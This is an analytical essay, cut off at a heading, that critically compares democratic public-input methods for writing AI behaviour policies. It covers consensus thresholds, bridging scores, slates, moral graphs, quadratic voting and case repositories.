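Participants couldn't rate all of the hundreds of answers, so a model predicted how each person would have voted on the ones they hadn't seen. Each group's agreement figures therefore consist largely of predicted votes. Some groups were also small at this stage. The team defined its groups so that each had at least 100 members in the final vote of 1,000 people, which could mean only about 30 in a first dialogue of 300.

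Software then ranked the answers by bridging support, meaning the lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, summarised the top answers to each question and drafted policy clauses from them. The team gave it two sample clauses to imitate. Under one, the assistant should help users engage with politics "rather than persuading them towards a particular viewpoint", so the sample gave GPT-4 a position on a disputed question as well as an example of good drafting.

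Each drafted clause received a score:

Justification = (how strongly the best supporting answer implies the clause) × (bridging support for that answer)

Each draft clause's score was GPT-4's rating of how strongly the underlying answer implied the clause, multiplied by the answer's bridging support. In the paper's example, from the work on vaccines, the draft clause said that the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The underlying answer said that if a user clearly intended to make a health decision, the AI should prioritise reputable sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. GPT-4 rated the implication at 0.8 and the answer had bridging support of 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48. The clause left out the condition about the user's intent and the advice to consult a professional, and it added the links and the peer-reviewed studies.

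An answer with 60% support in its least supportive group would have failed Anthropic's test, which required at least 72.3% in each group. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's groups were based on voting patterns, while the groups here were based on demographic questions.

GPT-4 typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the facilitators picked 7 to 15 that they considered diverse, coherent and well justified. Konya and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for this step or any other, and they don't list the discarded clauses. The facilitators could have dropped a clause because one group disliked it or because it resembled another. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that a biased or ignorant facilitator could damage the process's legitimacy.

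Experts the facilitators found through their personal networks revised the draft next. The experts included doctors, AI policy specialists, United Nations staff and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan dialogues on vaccines. The draft on medical advice had referred to "trusted sources" without defining them. A doctor suggested ranking them, and the team added a clause that put medical society guidelines first and individual doctors' opinions last.

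In the second dialogue, another 250 or 300 people were shown the revised draft and asked what concerned them about each section. The facilitators could then adjust the text to address the objections of those who did not support the policy. They also compiled a "citizens' statement", a selection of the most widely shared reasons for and against the policy.

About 1,000 people read this statement in the third dialogue before voting on each clause and on the policy as a whole. Unlike in Anthropic's pilot, the final voters therefore saw the losing side's arguments, although an argument that few people shared would probably not have been selected. The final vote had no pass mark and removed no clauses, so a clause with 63% support stayed in the policy.

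### Results of the three US runs

The team ran the process on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines, taking about two weeks for each. The costs in the table cover only the recruitment of participants, whom the team paid $12 to $15 an hour.

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants recruited | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Recruitment cost | $12,000 | $9,651 | $9,544 |
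| Support for the whole policy | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Democrats / Independents / Republicans | 78 / 72 / 74% | 85 / 79 / 77% | 87 / 76 / 72% |
| Lowest support in any group | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Support for single clauses | 63–81% | 76–94% | 64–95% |

According to OpenAI's summary, all the policy guidelines had over 72% support across Democrats, Independents and Republicans. The lower figure of 70% doesn't contradict this, because it is the support for the medical policy among women, Black participants, non-religious participants and those with no education beyond high school. The lowest figure among the parties was 72%, from Independents on medical advice and Republicans on vaccines, so "at least 72%" would be more accurate than "over 72%".

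OpenAI's statement is true only of the three complete policies. Six individual clauses had less than 72% support in the whole sample, so at least one party must have supported each of them at less than 72%. Four were about medical advice and two about vaccines. In the medical policy, the doctors' ranking of sources had 64% support, among the lowest of any clause. Expert revision had made the policy clearer, but it may also have reduced support for it.

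The policies would also have fallen short of the 0.723 that a statement needed in Anthropic's pilot. If Democrats and Republicans were the two opinion groups, multiplying their support would give 0.58 for medical advice, 0.65 for wars and 0.63 for vaccines. "Strong support across divides" therefore described weaker support here than Anthropic required. This doesn't show that the policies were worse, because it is harder to win support for a package of a dozen clauses than for one sentence.

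The choice of groups made a larger difference. In the final vote on medical advice, 87% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI supported the policy. Among those more concerned than excited, 54% supported it, 19% were unsure and 27% opposed it. The team did not group people by their attitudes to AI when it calculated bridging support. If it had, the lowest support in any group would have been 54% instead of 70%.

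People worried about AI were also underrepresented in the sample. They made up 26% of those voting on medical advice, compared with 52% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey from the same year. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could therefore be up to ten points lower. A majority of about 65% would still support the policy, but the largest dissenting group would make up more than half the population, and only just over half of that group would support it.

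The team also had GPT-4 compare each clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found no conflicts. Such a check can in principle protect people whom a consensus might harm, but GPT-4 rated at least 73% of the pairs in each policy as unrelated, so the test was not demanding.

### Whether revision settled the dispute over vaccines

The team chose vaccines as a stress test because the subject divides Americans politically. Konya and colleagues do not trace any vaccine clause from draft to final text, but readers can compare the draft clause on reputable sources with the final ones.

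| Text | Support |
|---|---|
| Draft: provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies | No vote |
| Final: communicate information sources, including links | 92% |
| Final: refer to trusted sources, in a fixed order from medical society guidelines down to doctors' opinions | 73% |
| Final: avoid misleading material such as laymen's opinions, pharmaceutical advertisements and other information without peer review | 89% |
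| Final: where medical consensus is absent, offer a range of evidence and journals from different perspectives | 64% |

The final text is more specific than the draft because it ranks sources to establish which should prevail, while the draft's term "reputable" could mean almost anything. Nearly everyone wanted the assistant to show its sources, but fewer agreed on which ones it should trust.

The clause closest to the political dispute had the lowest support in the vaccine policy, at 64%. Under it, the assistant should offer different perspectives, but only "when medical consensus is absent". A doctor and a vaccine sceptic could both vote for this while disagreeing about whether there is a consensus on the safety of a particular vaccine, because the clause leaves that question to the developer.

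Other clauses read like concessions to each side. Sceptics get an acknowledgement that vaccine harms are a legitimate subject, but most of the answer comes from the medical establishment. A clause headed "Acknowledge Potential Harms from Vaccines" had 86% support. It requires the assistant to answer safety questions with data from trusted sources, which the policy has already defined as starting with medical societies. Another, with 83% support, has the assistant explain how vaccines that reach the public have met safety standards.

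This is a real compromise, and a 72% vote among Republicans suggests that many people could accept it. A developer could also act on most of these clauses. But the policy as a whole seems to have won support by surrounding the disputed question with rules that people already agreed on, so it would be going too far to call it a consensus on vaccines.

### The people who opposed every restriction

According to OpenAI, a few people in each session opposed any restriction on an assistant's answers. Better drafting could not win them over. Changing "refuse" to "give a cautious answer" might satisfy someone who thinks a rule is too strict, but someone who rejects all such rules would still object.

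The vote on wars and conflicts gives a rough upper limit on how many people opposed all restrictions. A clause against revealing information that could endanger individuals had 94% support, and one against generating fake news or evidence had 91%. If opponents of all restrictions voted consistently, they made up at most 6% of that sample. Many more people objected to particular restrictions. For example, about a quarter did not support the clause on graphic content.

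Some clauses in the wars policy partly accommodate the objectors. Under one, the assistant should not withhold relevant information about historical conflicts but should put controversial views in context. Under another, it should not withhold verified information but should keep graphic details abstract. Konya and colleagues do not say whether these phrases came from objections in the second dialogue, and their paper does not mention the minority, which appears only in OpenAI's account.

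Measuring bridging support across demographic groups gave this minority almost no protection, so the citizens' statement was the natural place for its argument. The paper reproduces the three policies but not the statements, so readers can't check whether the final voters saw the case against restrictions.

I would not conclude that the minority should have had a veto.

A rule against helping someone make explosives affects people outside the conversation, and 90% of voters supported such a rule. But an organiser could have published the objection, with an estimate of how many people held it, with almost no effort.

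### Participants' trust and the clause on updating

The team asked participants about the process at the end of each dialogue. Across the dialogues, 87% found it enjoyable or meaningful, 75% trusted it to produce a policy reflecting informed public consensus, and 79% believed the team would use their contributions appropriately.

Trust in the process was 69% in the first dialogue, 76% in the second and 82% in the third. Participants in the first had proposed ideas without seeing the results, while those in the third had seen a finished policy. The team did not break the answers down by how people voted, so it is unclear whether outvoted participants also trusted the process.

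OpenAI reports that some participants across its grant programme were nervous about AI writing policy, but that the public still saw the Collective Dialogues process, which mixed AI and human steps, as trustworthy and legitimate. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it sounds. Before answering the trust questions in the second dialogue on wars, participants read a summary of how the team had identified points of consensus, created a policy from them and had experts refine it. The summary did not mention that GPT-4 had drafted the clauses.

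One popular clause said that the guidelines should be expanded and updated regularly as new issues arise and AI improves. OpenAI reports 85% support for this clause, the average for three differently worded versions. Support was 74% for the version in the medical policy, 92% for the one in the policy on wars and 88% for the one in the policy on vaccines. The version for wars also said that changes should be communicated transparently and promptly.

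A promise of revision can make a disliked rule easier to accept. OpenAI also reports that many grant teams saw public opinion change often, even from day to day, which is another reason to hold a new vote. But the revision clause sets no date and makes nobody responsible for reopening the question, so a dissatisfied participant could not have relied on it.

### When no wording wins every group

Konya and colleagues concede that their process does not directly handle cases where no consensus exists but someone still has to decide. They suggest replacing bridging support with another measure in such cases, and offer a formula that covers several of them. A proposal's score is a weighted average of its support in each group, with these weights:

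Weight of a group = e^(α × (lowest support in any group − this group's support)) × (group's share of the population)^β

When α is 0 and β is 1, the score is ordinary overall support. As α grows and β falls to 0, the score approaches the support of the least favourable group. For example, a proposal might have 92% support in a group that makes up four fifths of the population and 30% in the remaining fifth. It scores 80% with α at 0 and β at 1, and 44% with α at 2 and β at 0. If β stays at 0, the score approaches 30% as α grows further.

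The formula usefully makes the choice explicit, but an organiser still has to decide how much a reluctant minority should count. Fixing the two numbers before the vote would be best, since anyone who sets them afterwards can choose which proposals win.

*Chain of Alignment*, a later study by Feng, Chen and colleagues, used the same kind of dialogue but asked the public for less detail. The public set objectives for how a model should behave, and experts worked out rules to achieve them. The researchers tried this in three areas related to mental health. The objectives had the support of at least 96% of the US public, with a margin of error of two points.

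No clause from 2023 had support that high. The medical policy's clause on mental health crises, which specified a kind tone, a suggestion to seek help and current hotline numbers, had 76%. The questions were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone, but people generally find it easier to agree on an aim than on the means. Some of the disagreement may have moved to the stage where experts write the rules. Leaving it to experts could be sensible for clinical questions, but less so for disputes about values, where they have no special claim to decide.

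### How Aligned accepted guidelines

On the Aligned platform, participants proposed guidelines for an AI and rated other people's. *Aligned* (Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues, 2023) reports that tests with 680 people produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93% overall support, and that the platform inspired confidence and enjoyment.

Any rewriting seems to have taken place early. The informal notes in *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* list a step in which AI refines a proposed guideline, along with a reminder to avoid partisan language. Neutral wording can stop people from rejecting a reasonable idea because it sounds like the other party's, but it can also remove the part of a proposal that its author cared about most.

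The code that selected guidelines, Energize AI's *Aggregation Module* (2023), is public. By default, it accepts a guideline only if the guideline has at least five ratings, at least 80% of them are "helpful", and its bridging score is above 0.375. The team may have used other settings for the 30 published guidelines.

The bridging score comes from a version of the Community Notes algorithm. The program tries to predict every rating as a sum of four parts:

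Predicted rating = overall average + rater's general generosity + guideline's general appeal + (rater's position × guideline's position)

The method uses the ratings to place raters and guidelines on a single scale. If only people at one end like a guideline, the match between their positions and the guideline's accounts for most of their support, and the guideline's general appeal, which is its bridging score, stays low. If people at both ends like it, that match can't explain their support, so the score rises. The method doesn't need demographic questions or a division into groups, but a single scale can capture only the main line of disagreement.

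The minimum of five ratings is very low. If 60% of the public would call a guideline helpful, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least four of five raters will do so. The guideline would still need a high enough bridging score, but the program treats a score based on five ratings the same as one based on five hundred. Polis, by contrast, pulls scores based on few votes towards one half.

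The 80% requirement also helps explain the 93% support. If the team calculated that figure from the same ratings it used to choose the guidelines, every guideline already had at least 80% support. Collective Dialogues measured support in a separate vote, which is a harder test, and its figures were lower.

Guidelines that missed any of the three requirements stayed out of the constitution, and the code has no step for revising them. It keeps their scores, though, and can run again as ratings come in. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI Grant Program Updates* describes the constitution as continuously updated. New ratings could therefore add a rejected guideline or remove an accepted one. This is a modest advantage over a single vote, but a guideline that divides people would probably get in only if their opinions changed.

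### How Recursive Public dealt with split votes

The Recursive Public project brought together Chatham House, a British think tank; vTaiwan, a civic technology community in Taiwan; and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212. The groups consisted of volunteers and invited contacts rather than representative samples. In the international group, 52% were from the United Kingdom and 52% worked in or around AI.

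Participants voted on statements using Polis. The team called agreement of 70% or more "firm consensus" and 90% or more "super-consensual". It logged every moderation decision, which would have been useful for Anthropic's moderators to do too. The team moved contentious subjects to a second, narrower discussion, which it called a deep dive.

In the first discussion, the international group gave its priorities for governing AI. Of 389 statements, 307 reached firm consensus, and 171 of those were super-consensual. In the deep dive, participants discussed whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights should vary with local culture or law. In the youth group, only 2 of 51 statements reached firm consensus.

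Devine and colleagues conclude that agreement on broad questions may break down when people face narrower decisions. That is plausible, but the Taiwanese group discussed the same subject and reached firm consensus on 43 of 75 statements. The drop in the youth group must therefore be partly due to who took part or how people wrote the statements. The team had also picked the subject because it was difficult.

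The counting rule exaggerated the split as well. The report gives the votes on four statements to illustrate the division in the youth group:

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Share agreeing, without passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a country's laws even if it does not respect human rights | 74 | 195 | 28% |
| Reflect religious traditions in very religious countries | 144 | 106 | 58% |
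| Give different answers on women's rights in different countries | 55 | 207 | 21% |
| Make no decisions where there is an ethical dilemma | 102 | 36 | 74% |

Participants look evenly divided only on the statement about religious traditions. Nearly four fifths of those who took a side rejected giving different answers on women's rights. When the team mapped the international group's results by topic, it counted a statement as consensus if at least 75% gave the same answer, whether they agreed or disagreed. It therefore reported a consensus against world government. By that rule, if few people passed, the youth group had a consensus against giving different answers on women's rights. The figures combine the opinion groups, so those groups may still have differed on this statement.

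Together, the votes suggest a possible compromise in which an AI could respect local traditions without changing its position on women's rights. Claude, which the team used to summarise the discussion, similarly proposed principles based on international human rights law, with local adaptation restricted where core values were at stake. The team presented this as one of several options but reported no vote on it. A second round with that wording would have shown whether the compromise worked, and it could have been quick, since the youth discussion had taken only two days.

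In Taiwan, about 40 people met in person to discuss the results, and the team reported agreement and disagreement side by side. Most participants thought AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, but they disagreed about who should. They also disagreed about whether models should adapt their answers to local conditions, but most thought users should be able to switch between versions. That would let people with opposing views use the same system without settling who is right first, although someone would still have to decide what users could switch on and off.

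## Keeping several positions and recording how strongly people hold them

Four other OpenAI grant teams didn't need participants to agree on one text. Generative Social Choice gave each sizeable minority a statement of its own. Democratic Fine-Tuning asked people which of two values was wiser, Inclusive.AI let them put more weight on the questions they cared about, and Case Law for AI Policy collected judgments on particular cases. All four methods keep information that a consensus filter discards. But a chatbot gives one answer at a time, so a developer using any of them still has to decide which position the answer should follow.

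### How a slate represents minorities

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, set out to condense many people's written opinions into a slate, a short list of statements that represents them in proportion to their numbers. The length of the slate determines how large a group must be to claim a place on it. With 100 participants and five statements, the calculation is:

100 ÷ 5 = 20

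Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 want to ban chatbots from adapting to individual users and the other 80 want to allow it with the user's consent. The ban has 20% support, so it fails any majority threshold. It would also fail Anthropic's test if Polis put the 20 in their own opinion group and nobody else agreed with them, because the group-aware consensus would be 1 × 0 = 0. But on a slate of five statements, the ban gets one place and versions of the consent rule get four.

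The formal guarantee is called balanced justified representation. A slate passes if participants can be assigned to its five statements, 20 to each, so that no group of 20 or more has a shared complaint. A group has a shared complaint if, for some rating level, every member rates their assigned statement below that level and would rate the same alternative statement at or above it. The alternative can be a statement that nobody has written yet.

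Assigning the same number of participants to each statement prevents a small group from taking too many places on the slate. If two thirds of people hold one view and a third hold another, a slate of three could give the larger group one statement and the smaller group two. Everyone would have a statement they liked, which would satisfy an older version of the guarantee. Under the balanced version, each statement can represent only a third of the participants, so the slate fails because the larger group needs two statements.

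Fish and colleagues build the slate one statement at a time. They use a language model to search for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. They then set aside the 20 people who like that statement most and repeat the search with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because one satisfied member is enough to end a group's complaint. In the example above, one of the 20 opponents might like the consent rule as much as the ban and be set aside in the first round. The other 19 then can't fill a place alone. They may get a milder statement that also suits a 20th person, or nothing close to what they wanted. A group that starts with only 19 members has no claim either, although it would need only ten if the slate had ten statements. The length of the slate therefore determines how large a minority must be to have a claim, so the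 organiser should choose it before reading the answers.

The proof also assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement, and GPT-4 could do neither. When the team asked it to write for a large group, the results tended to be bland, so they also had it write for small clusters of like-minded people and picked the candidate with the best predicted ratings. In a later pilot on abortion, with a newer model, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. This is accurate enough to find popular statements, but the model could easily misplace a few people at the edge of a group of 20.

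### The pilot on chatbot personalization

In November 2023 the team asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Participants considered three scenarios, answered four open questions and rated six example statements. The resulting slate, in shortened form, was:

1. Give users control over the extent of personalization and the data they supply.
2. Always let users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data.
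3. Put user privacy and data security first.
4. Avoid false or misleading information.
5. Emphasise privacy and require consent for data collection.

Four of the five statements make nearly the same point about privacy. That is roughly proportional, since 72 of the 100 participants had raised privacy or user control in their own words, enough for about three and a half of the five places. Truthfulness came up in 48 people's answers, but 32 of those people were among the 72. Still, a product team would probably learn more from one statement on privacy and one on truthfulness, each with its percentage, than from four variations on privacy.

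A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), offers a way to avoid the repetition. Each statement has a size, such as its length, and represents people in proportion to that size. If the slate has room for 100 words and there are 100 participants, a 60-word statement represents 60 of them. The follow-up also addresses the problem that giving two opposed views equal space would mislead readers about public opinion when one view is far more common.

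To check the 2023 slate, the team showed it to a new sample of 100 people, who rated how well each statement captured their opinion. The team then matched 20 people to each statement. Seventy-five people said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

Using a new sample was a good choice because it tested the statements on people whose answers GPT-4 had never seen. Fish and colleagues also take each group's clear preference for its own statement over the other four as a sign of real differences in opinion, but this evidence is weaker because the team used the same ratings to form the groups. Some preference for the assigned statement would appear even if people had rated the four privacy statements almost at random. It would be more useful to compare the 93 with the number who felt equally well represented by the single most popular statement.

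The other seven had varied objections. Four didn't trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and at least three doubted that chatbots can tell what is true. Three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks to privacy, which conflicts with most of the slate. Fish and colleagues reply that the guarantee covers only large, cohesive groups. They are correct, but the slate still omitted the view most opposed to its main theme, as a majority vote would have done.

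A developer could adopt all five statements, since none rules out another. This is partly because every statement began with "The most important rule for chatbot personalization is", so participants who disagreed were mostly disagreeing about priorities. A slate on abortion could easily contain statements that can't all be satisfied at once.

In that case the developer could use the slate as a description of public opinion and train the model to present each position when someone asks about the subject. It could also let users choose a position, or train on all five in equal shares, as Anthropic did with its 75 principles, but with equal shares some comparisons would reward an answer that others penalised. Proportional representation makes sense for a parliament because its members go on to debate and vote, but a model trained on a slate has no such stage unless the developer adds one.

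### Asking which value is wiser

In Democratic Fine-Tuning, participants say what an AI should take into account when it answers, and then judge which of these considerations are wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Their team at the Meaning Alignment Institute recruited 500 Americans matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the project, and Lowe worked there during most of the research.

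Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, who asked what she should do. The others were from a parent whose son refused to do his homework and from someone asking which weapons the 6 January rioters had used.

A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant and wrote a value card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The team counts something as a value only if the person sees paying attention to it as part of living well. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend expresses a value by wanting a place that suits an intimate conversation, while checking that it is open is just practical. When participants answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked for personal stories or role models until it found the value behind it. About 97%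 of participants ended up with a card, and 85 cards remained after duplicates were merged.

Participants next read three short stories, also by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another. In one, a parent who used to focus on inspiring discipline comes to believe that encouraging a child's curiosity better addresses what mattered all along. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the team drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and 100 such arrows make up the moral graph.

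The team used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them, to find the winning values. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, some of the support for B passes to C, even if nobody compared A with C. This assumes that judgments of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this over a single step and say it needs more research.

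They hope this ranking brings out expertise without anyone having to choose the experts. Their example is a card called "Informed Autonomy", the most common among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, the card rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This evidence is interesting but thin, because the card came up in 22% of 60 conversations, or about 13, and is one value on one question.

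### What happened to one objection to abortion

The team's software rated one participant's answer to the abortion question the most ideological, and the team published her full interview. She first wrote that the girl should not have the abortion because it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she described a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said her faith had matured since then and she now turned to the Bible for guidance.

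The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", which said ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christian users, and explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide interactions with all users. She objected again. When it asked a third time, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. The card printed with the transcript doesn't mention her condition.

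The reassurance was also misleading. *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report, gives the goal as one model that works for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures. Her card was a candidate for guiding that model's answers to everyone.

Other participants then judged a value called "Faith-anchored personal growth" to be wiser than those around it. Under this value, ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Neither of her original positions remained by that point, and nobody voted on whether ChatGPT should advise against abortion or support people in religions other than Christianity.

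Klingefjord and colleagues would call the first of these an ideological slogan and say that the interview revealed the value behind it. They argue that many conflicts of values are illusory for this reason. Their argument is reasonable for a chatbot advising a stranger, because people who will never agree about abortion may still agree that the girl should have wise people to talk to. The team reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for the answer while still disagreeing about abortion itself.

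The argument is weaker for her second position. She was answering the team's question about how an AI should treat its users, and she repeated her answer when the chatbot challenged it. Most participants would probably have rejected this position, but they never voted on it.

### Whether the people whose values lost thought it was fair

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89% of participants found the outcome fair, but they describe this figure in three ways. In the abstract, it is the share who thought the final moral graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. In the main text, each participant saw their own value beside two neighbouring values, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value over their own.

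A person can think that their value lost fairly and still prefer it. The main text has the most detailed account of what participants saw, and its 89% figure is encouraging. But the figure covers participants in general, so it doesn't establish that 89% of the losing side accepted the result. Participants also judged only a small part of the graph, not all 85 values.

The team compared Democratic Fine-Tuning with Polis by running two Polis votes of 300 people each, one of which repeated the Anthropic pilot's question with some of its seed statements. Democratic Fine-Tuning scored higher on every question the team considered relevant to legitimacy, and about 75% of its participants said they had gained respect for the others. Part of the difference may come from the interview, since many people enjoy talking about their lives to an attentive listener. *OpenAI x DFT* sensibly warns that satisfaction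 will probably fall once a model acts on the graph and people dislike some of the results.

The graph contained very little open conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues left out about 4% of comparisons because participants couldn't settle them. In the first report, two of the 71 arrows with enough votes were contested. The team also ignored one small loop, in which the arrows led back to where they started.

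The low figures partly reflect how the team chose the comparisons. GPT-4 first grouped values that could plausibly be wiser versions of one another, then wrote stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants read a case for only one side before voting. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that GPT-4's own biases could affect the stories. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4 write every story in both directions and giving each version to half the participants. If both versions won a majority, the votes would reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

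### What a developer could train on from a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to train on the graph. In the first, software identifies the context of a conversation and looks up the highest-ranked value for it. People or a language model then rate possible answers by how well they fit that value's card. In the second, the developer generates an answer for each value that applies and trains a reward model to prefer answers based on wiser values. The reward model then scores answers during training. The team had not yet tested either method on a finished model.

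The cards are more specific than Anthropic's principles, and each is tied to a context, so the graph can assign one value to cases where a user asks for facts and another to cases where the user is upset. That removes some of the conflicts Anthropic left its model to resolve. But the developer still has to decide what happens where the graph has no arrow. Klingefjord and colleagues would leave those cases to the model's discretion. For disputes in which one side can gain only if the other loses, they suggest separate personalized models or an ordinary vote, so the hardest disagreements would still be handled by the methods the graph was meant to improve on.

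### Voting with tokens

None of the methods described so far distinguishes someone who mildly prefers a rule from someone who would stop using a product without it. OpenAI reports that the Inclusive.AI team tried to record this difference by giving people voting tokens to spread across many statements. In one version, called quadratic voting, the cost in tokens is the square of the number of votes a person casts on a statement, so three votes cost 9 tokens and ten cost 100.

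In an invented example, 100 people have 100 tokens each. Each supporter of a rule cares a little about it and spends 9 tokens, which buys three votes. Each opponent cares a lot and spends 49, which buys seven. The table gives the result under three ways of counting.

| Supporters and opponents | One vote each | Every token counts as a vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | Passes, 60 to 40 | Fails, 540 to 1,960 | Fails, 180 to 280 |
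| 80 and 20 | Passes, 80 to 20 | Fails, 720 to 980 | Passes, 240 to 140 |

Quadratic voting lets a determined 40% block a rule that the majority barely cares about, but not a determined 20%. If every token counted as one vote, the 20% could block it too. Under quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue takes n² tokens, so someone who puts all 100 tokens on one issue gets only ten votes. This keeps people from gaining too much by concentrating their tokens.

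The result also depends on everyone having the same number of tokens. If the 20 opponents had 400 tokens each and spent the same share on this rule, each would spend 196 tokens and cast 14 votes. The opponents would win 280 to 240.

Very small groups lose even if they care intensely. The people who opposed every restriction in the Collective Dialogues sessions made up at most about 6% of one sample. Even if six people out of 100 used their full allotment to cast 60 votes, the other 94 would still outvote them with one vote each. Unlike the percentages, the vote count would at least have recorded how strongly the six felt.

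According to OpenAI, the team found that people saw a voting method as more democratic and fair if it showed how strongly they felt and gave everyone an equal say, but OpenAI gives no figures. A later study with the same tool, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), was about how AI models interpret political videos. Its participants felt their contributions were meaningful, particularly under quadratic voting with equal power, which the researchers thought helped minority voices.

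These results are plausible together, since equal budgets are easy to defend and people like to show what matters to them. The researchers also argue that this kind of governance can leave people more satisfied than decisions made by a few companies. But they leave a comparison with top-down moderation to future work, so the claim is still a hypothesis. It would also help to know whether people on the losing side found the vote fair, since they have the most reason to complain when quadratic voting overrules a majority.

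A developer could use the totals as training weights, as the Anthropic team considered doing with GAC scores, or to choose where to offer a setting. If most people mildly favour a default and a minority feels strongly about it, letting that minority switch it off barely affects the majority. When no setting is possible, the developer still has to pick a side. The organiser has also already influenced the result by choosing which statements go on the ballot. People who must divide their tokens among 50 statements will put fewer on each than people who see five. Splitting one disputed subject into several statements also forces those who care about it to spread their tokens more thinly.

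### Judging cases instead of principles

Case Law for AI Policy, a project based mainly at the University of Washington, asked people to judge answers to specific questions. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) started with 33 requests for legal advice, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game company that sells its users' data and runs advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should include.

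In August 2023 the team discussed such cases with 20 legal experts in six online workshops. The experts compared five kinds of response:

- a warning that the request may violate the content policy
- a refusal that recommends a professional
- general advice without facts
- a specific answer that cites relevant laws
- a follow-up question

They also named the details that would change their minds. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play its games and what data its advertisers collect.

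GPT-4 then varied each case by changing one detail at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. Under the team's process, members of the public rate all five responses to a case on three five-point scales: how appropriate the response is to them, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question.

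These ratings can reveal disagreement that a vote on a principle would miss. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that an AI should give helpful legal information, and about 85% of people in each of two opinion groups accept its specific answer for a game played only by adults. When many players are children, acceptance stays at 80% in one group but falls to 35% in the other. An organiser would then know that the groups disagree about children's data, not about legal advice in general. The vote on advice in Anthropic's pilot couldn't show this kind of distinction.

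The separate questions about harm also help, because someone may be happy to receive a detailed legal answer but worry that others will misuse it. On a single agree-or-disagree question, that person has to choose one of these views or pass.

People who disagree about principles can also agree about a particular case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, whose author has since begun working with the team, connects the method with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. Two people may both want the chatbot to ask the game company a follow-up question, one because she distrusts AI and the other because he wants a more precise answer. A developer can act on their agreement even though their reasons differ, but those reasons could lead them to disagree about the next case.

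The method needs many judgments. If each of the 33 cases had five important details and three variations on each, there would be 495 new cases. With thirty raters per case, legal advice alone would require 14,850 sets of ratings, so an organiser would do better to start with the few details on which the experts disagreed.

Feng and colleagues also treat some uncertainty as a reason to revise or drop a case. They consider a case a poor precedent if it is ambiguous or if people don't much care about the outcome, and they let participants edit the details. This is a better response to an unsettled statement than counting passes against it. But it doesn't help when a case is clear and still divides people. If half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had given it 3. A useful repository would therefore keep the full spread of ratings for each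 group.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that the method requires someone to decide in advance who counts as an expert. Feng and colleagues did select their experts mostly by degrees, licences and professional practice. That seems reasonable for legal advice, and arguably safer than waiting for expertise to emerge from votes on short stories. It would be harder to defend on abortion or religion, where a professional licence doesn't give anyone's values more authority.

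A developer could train a model on the highest-rated responses or keep the cases in a separate database. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes the second approach. The person or AI making a decision retrieves similar past cases, selects the ones that apply and bases the new judgment on them. Because the cases stay outside the model, a developer can correct one without retraining and use the same collection with another model. In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also worked with specific cases, pairing contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria drawn from a crowd.

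With a database, the software chooses between positions when it selects the precedents that resemble a new request. A question about a game for teenagers could match the case about adults or the one about children, which may call for different answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that different communities could use the process to build their own collections. This would preserve disagreement between communities, but the developer would have to decide which collection applies to each user and what to do when a user belongs to two communities that disagree.

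## How Meta's Community Forums reported disagreement without a threshold

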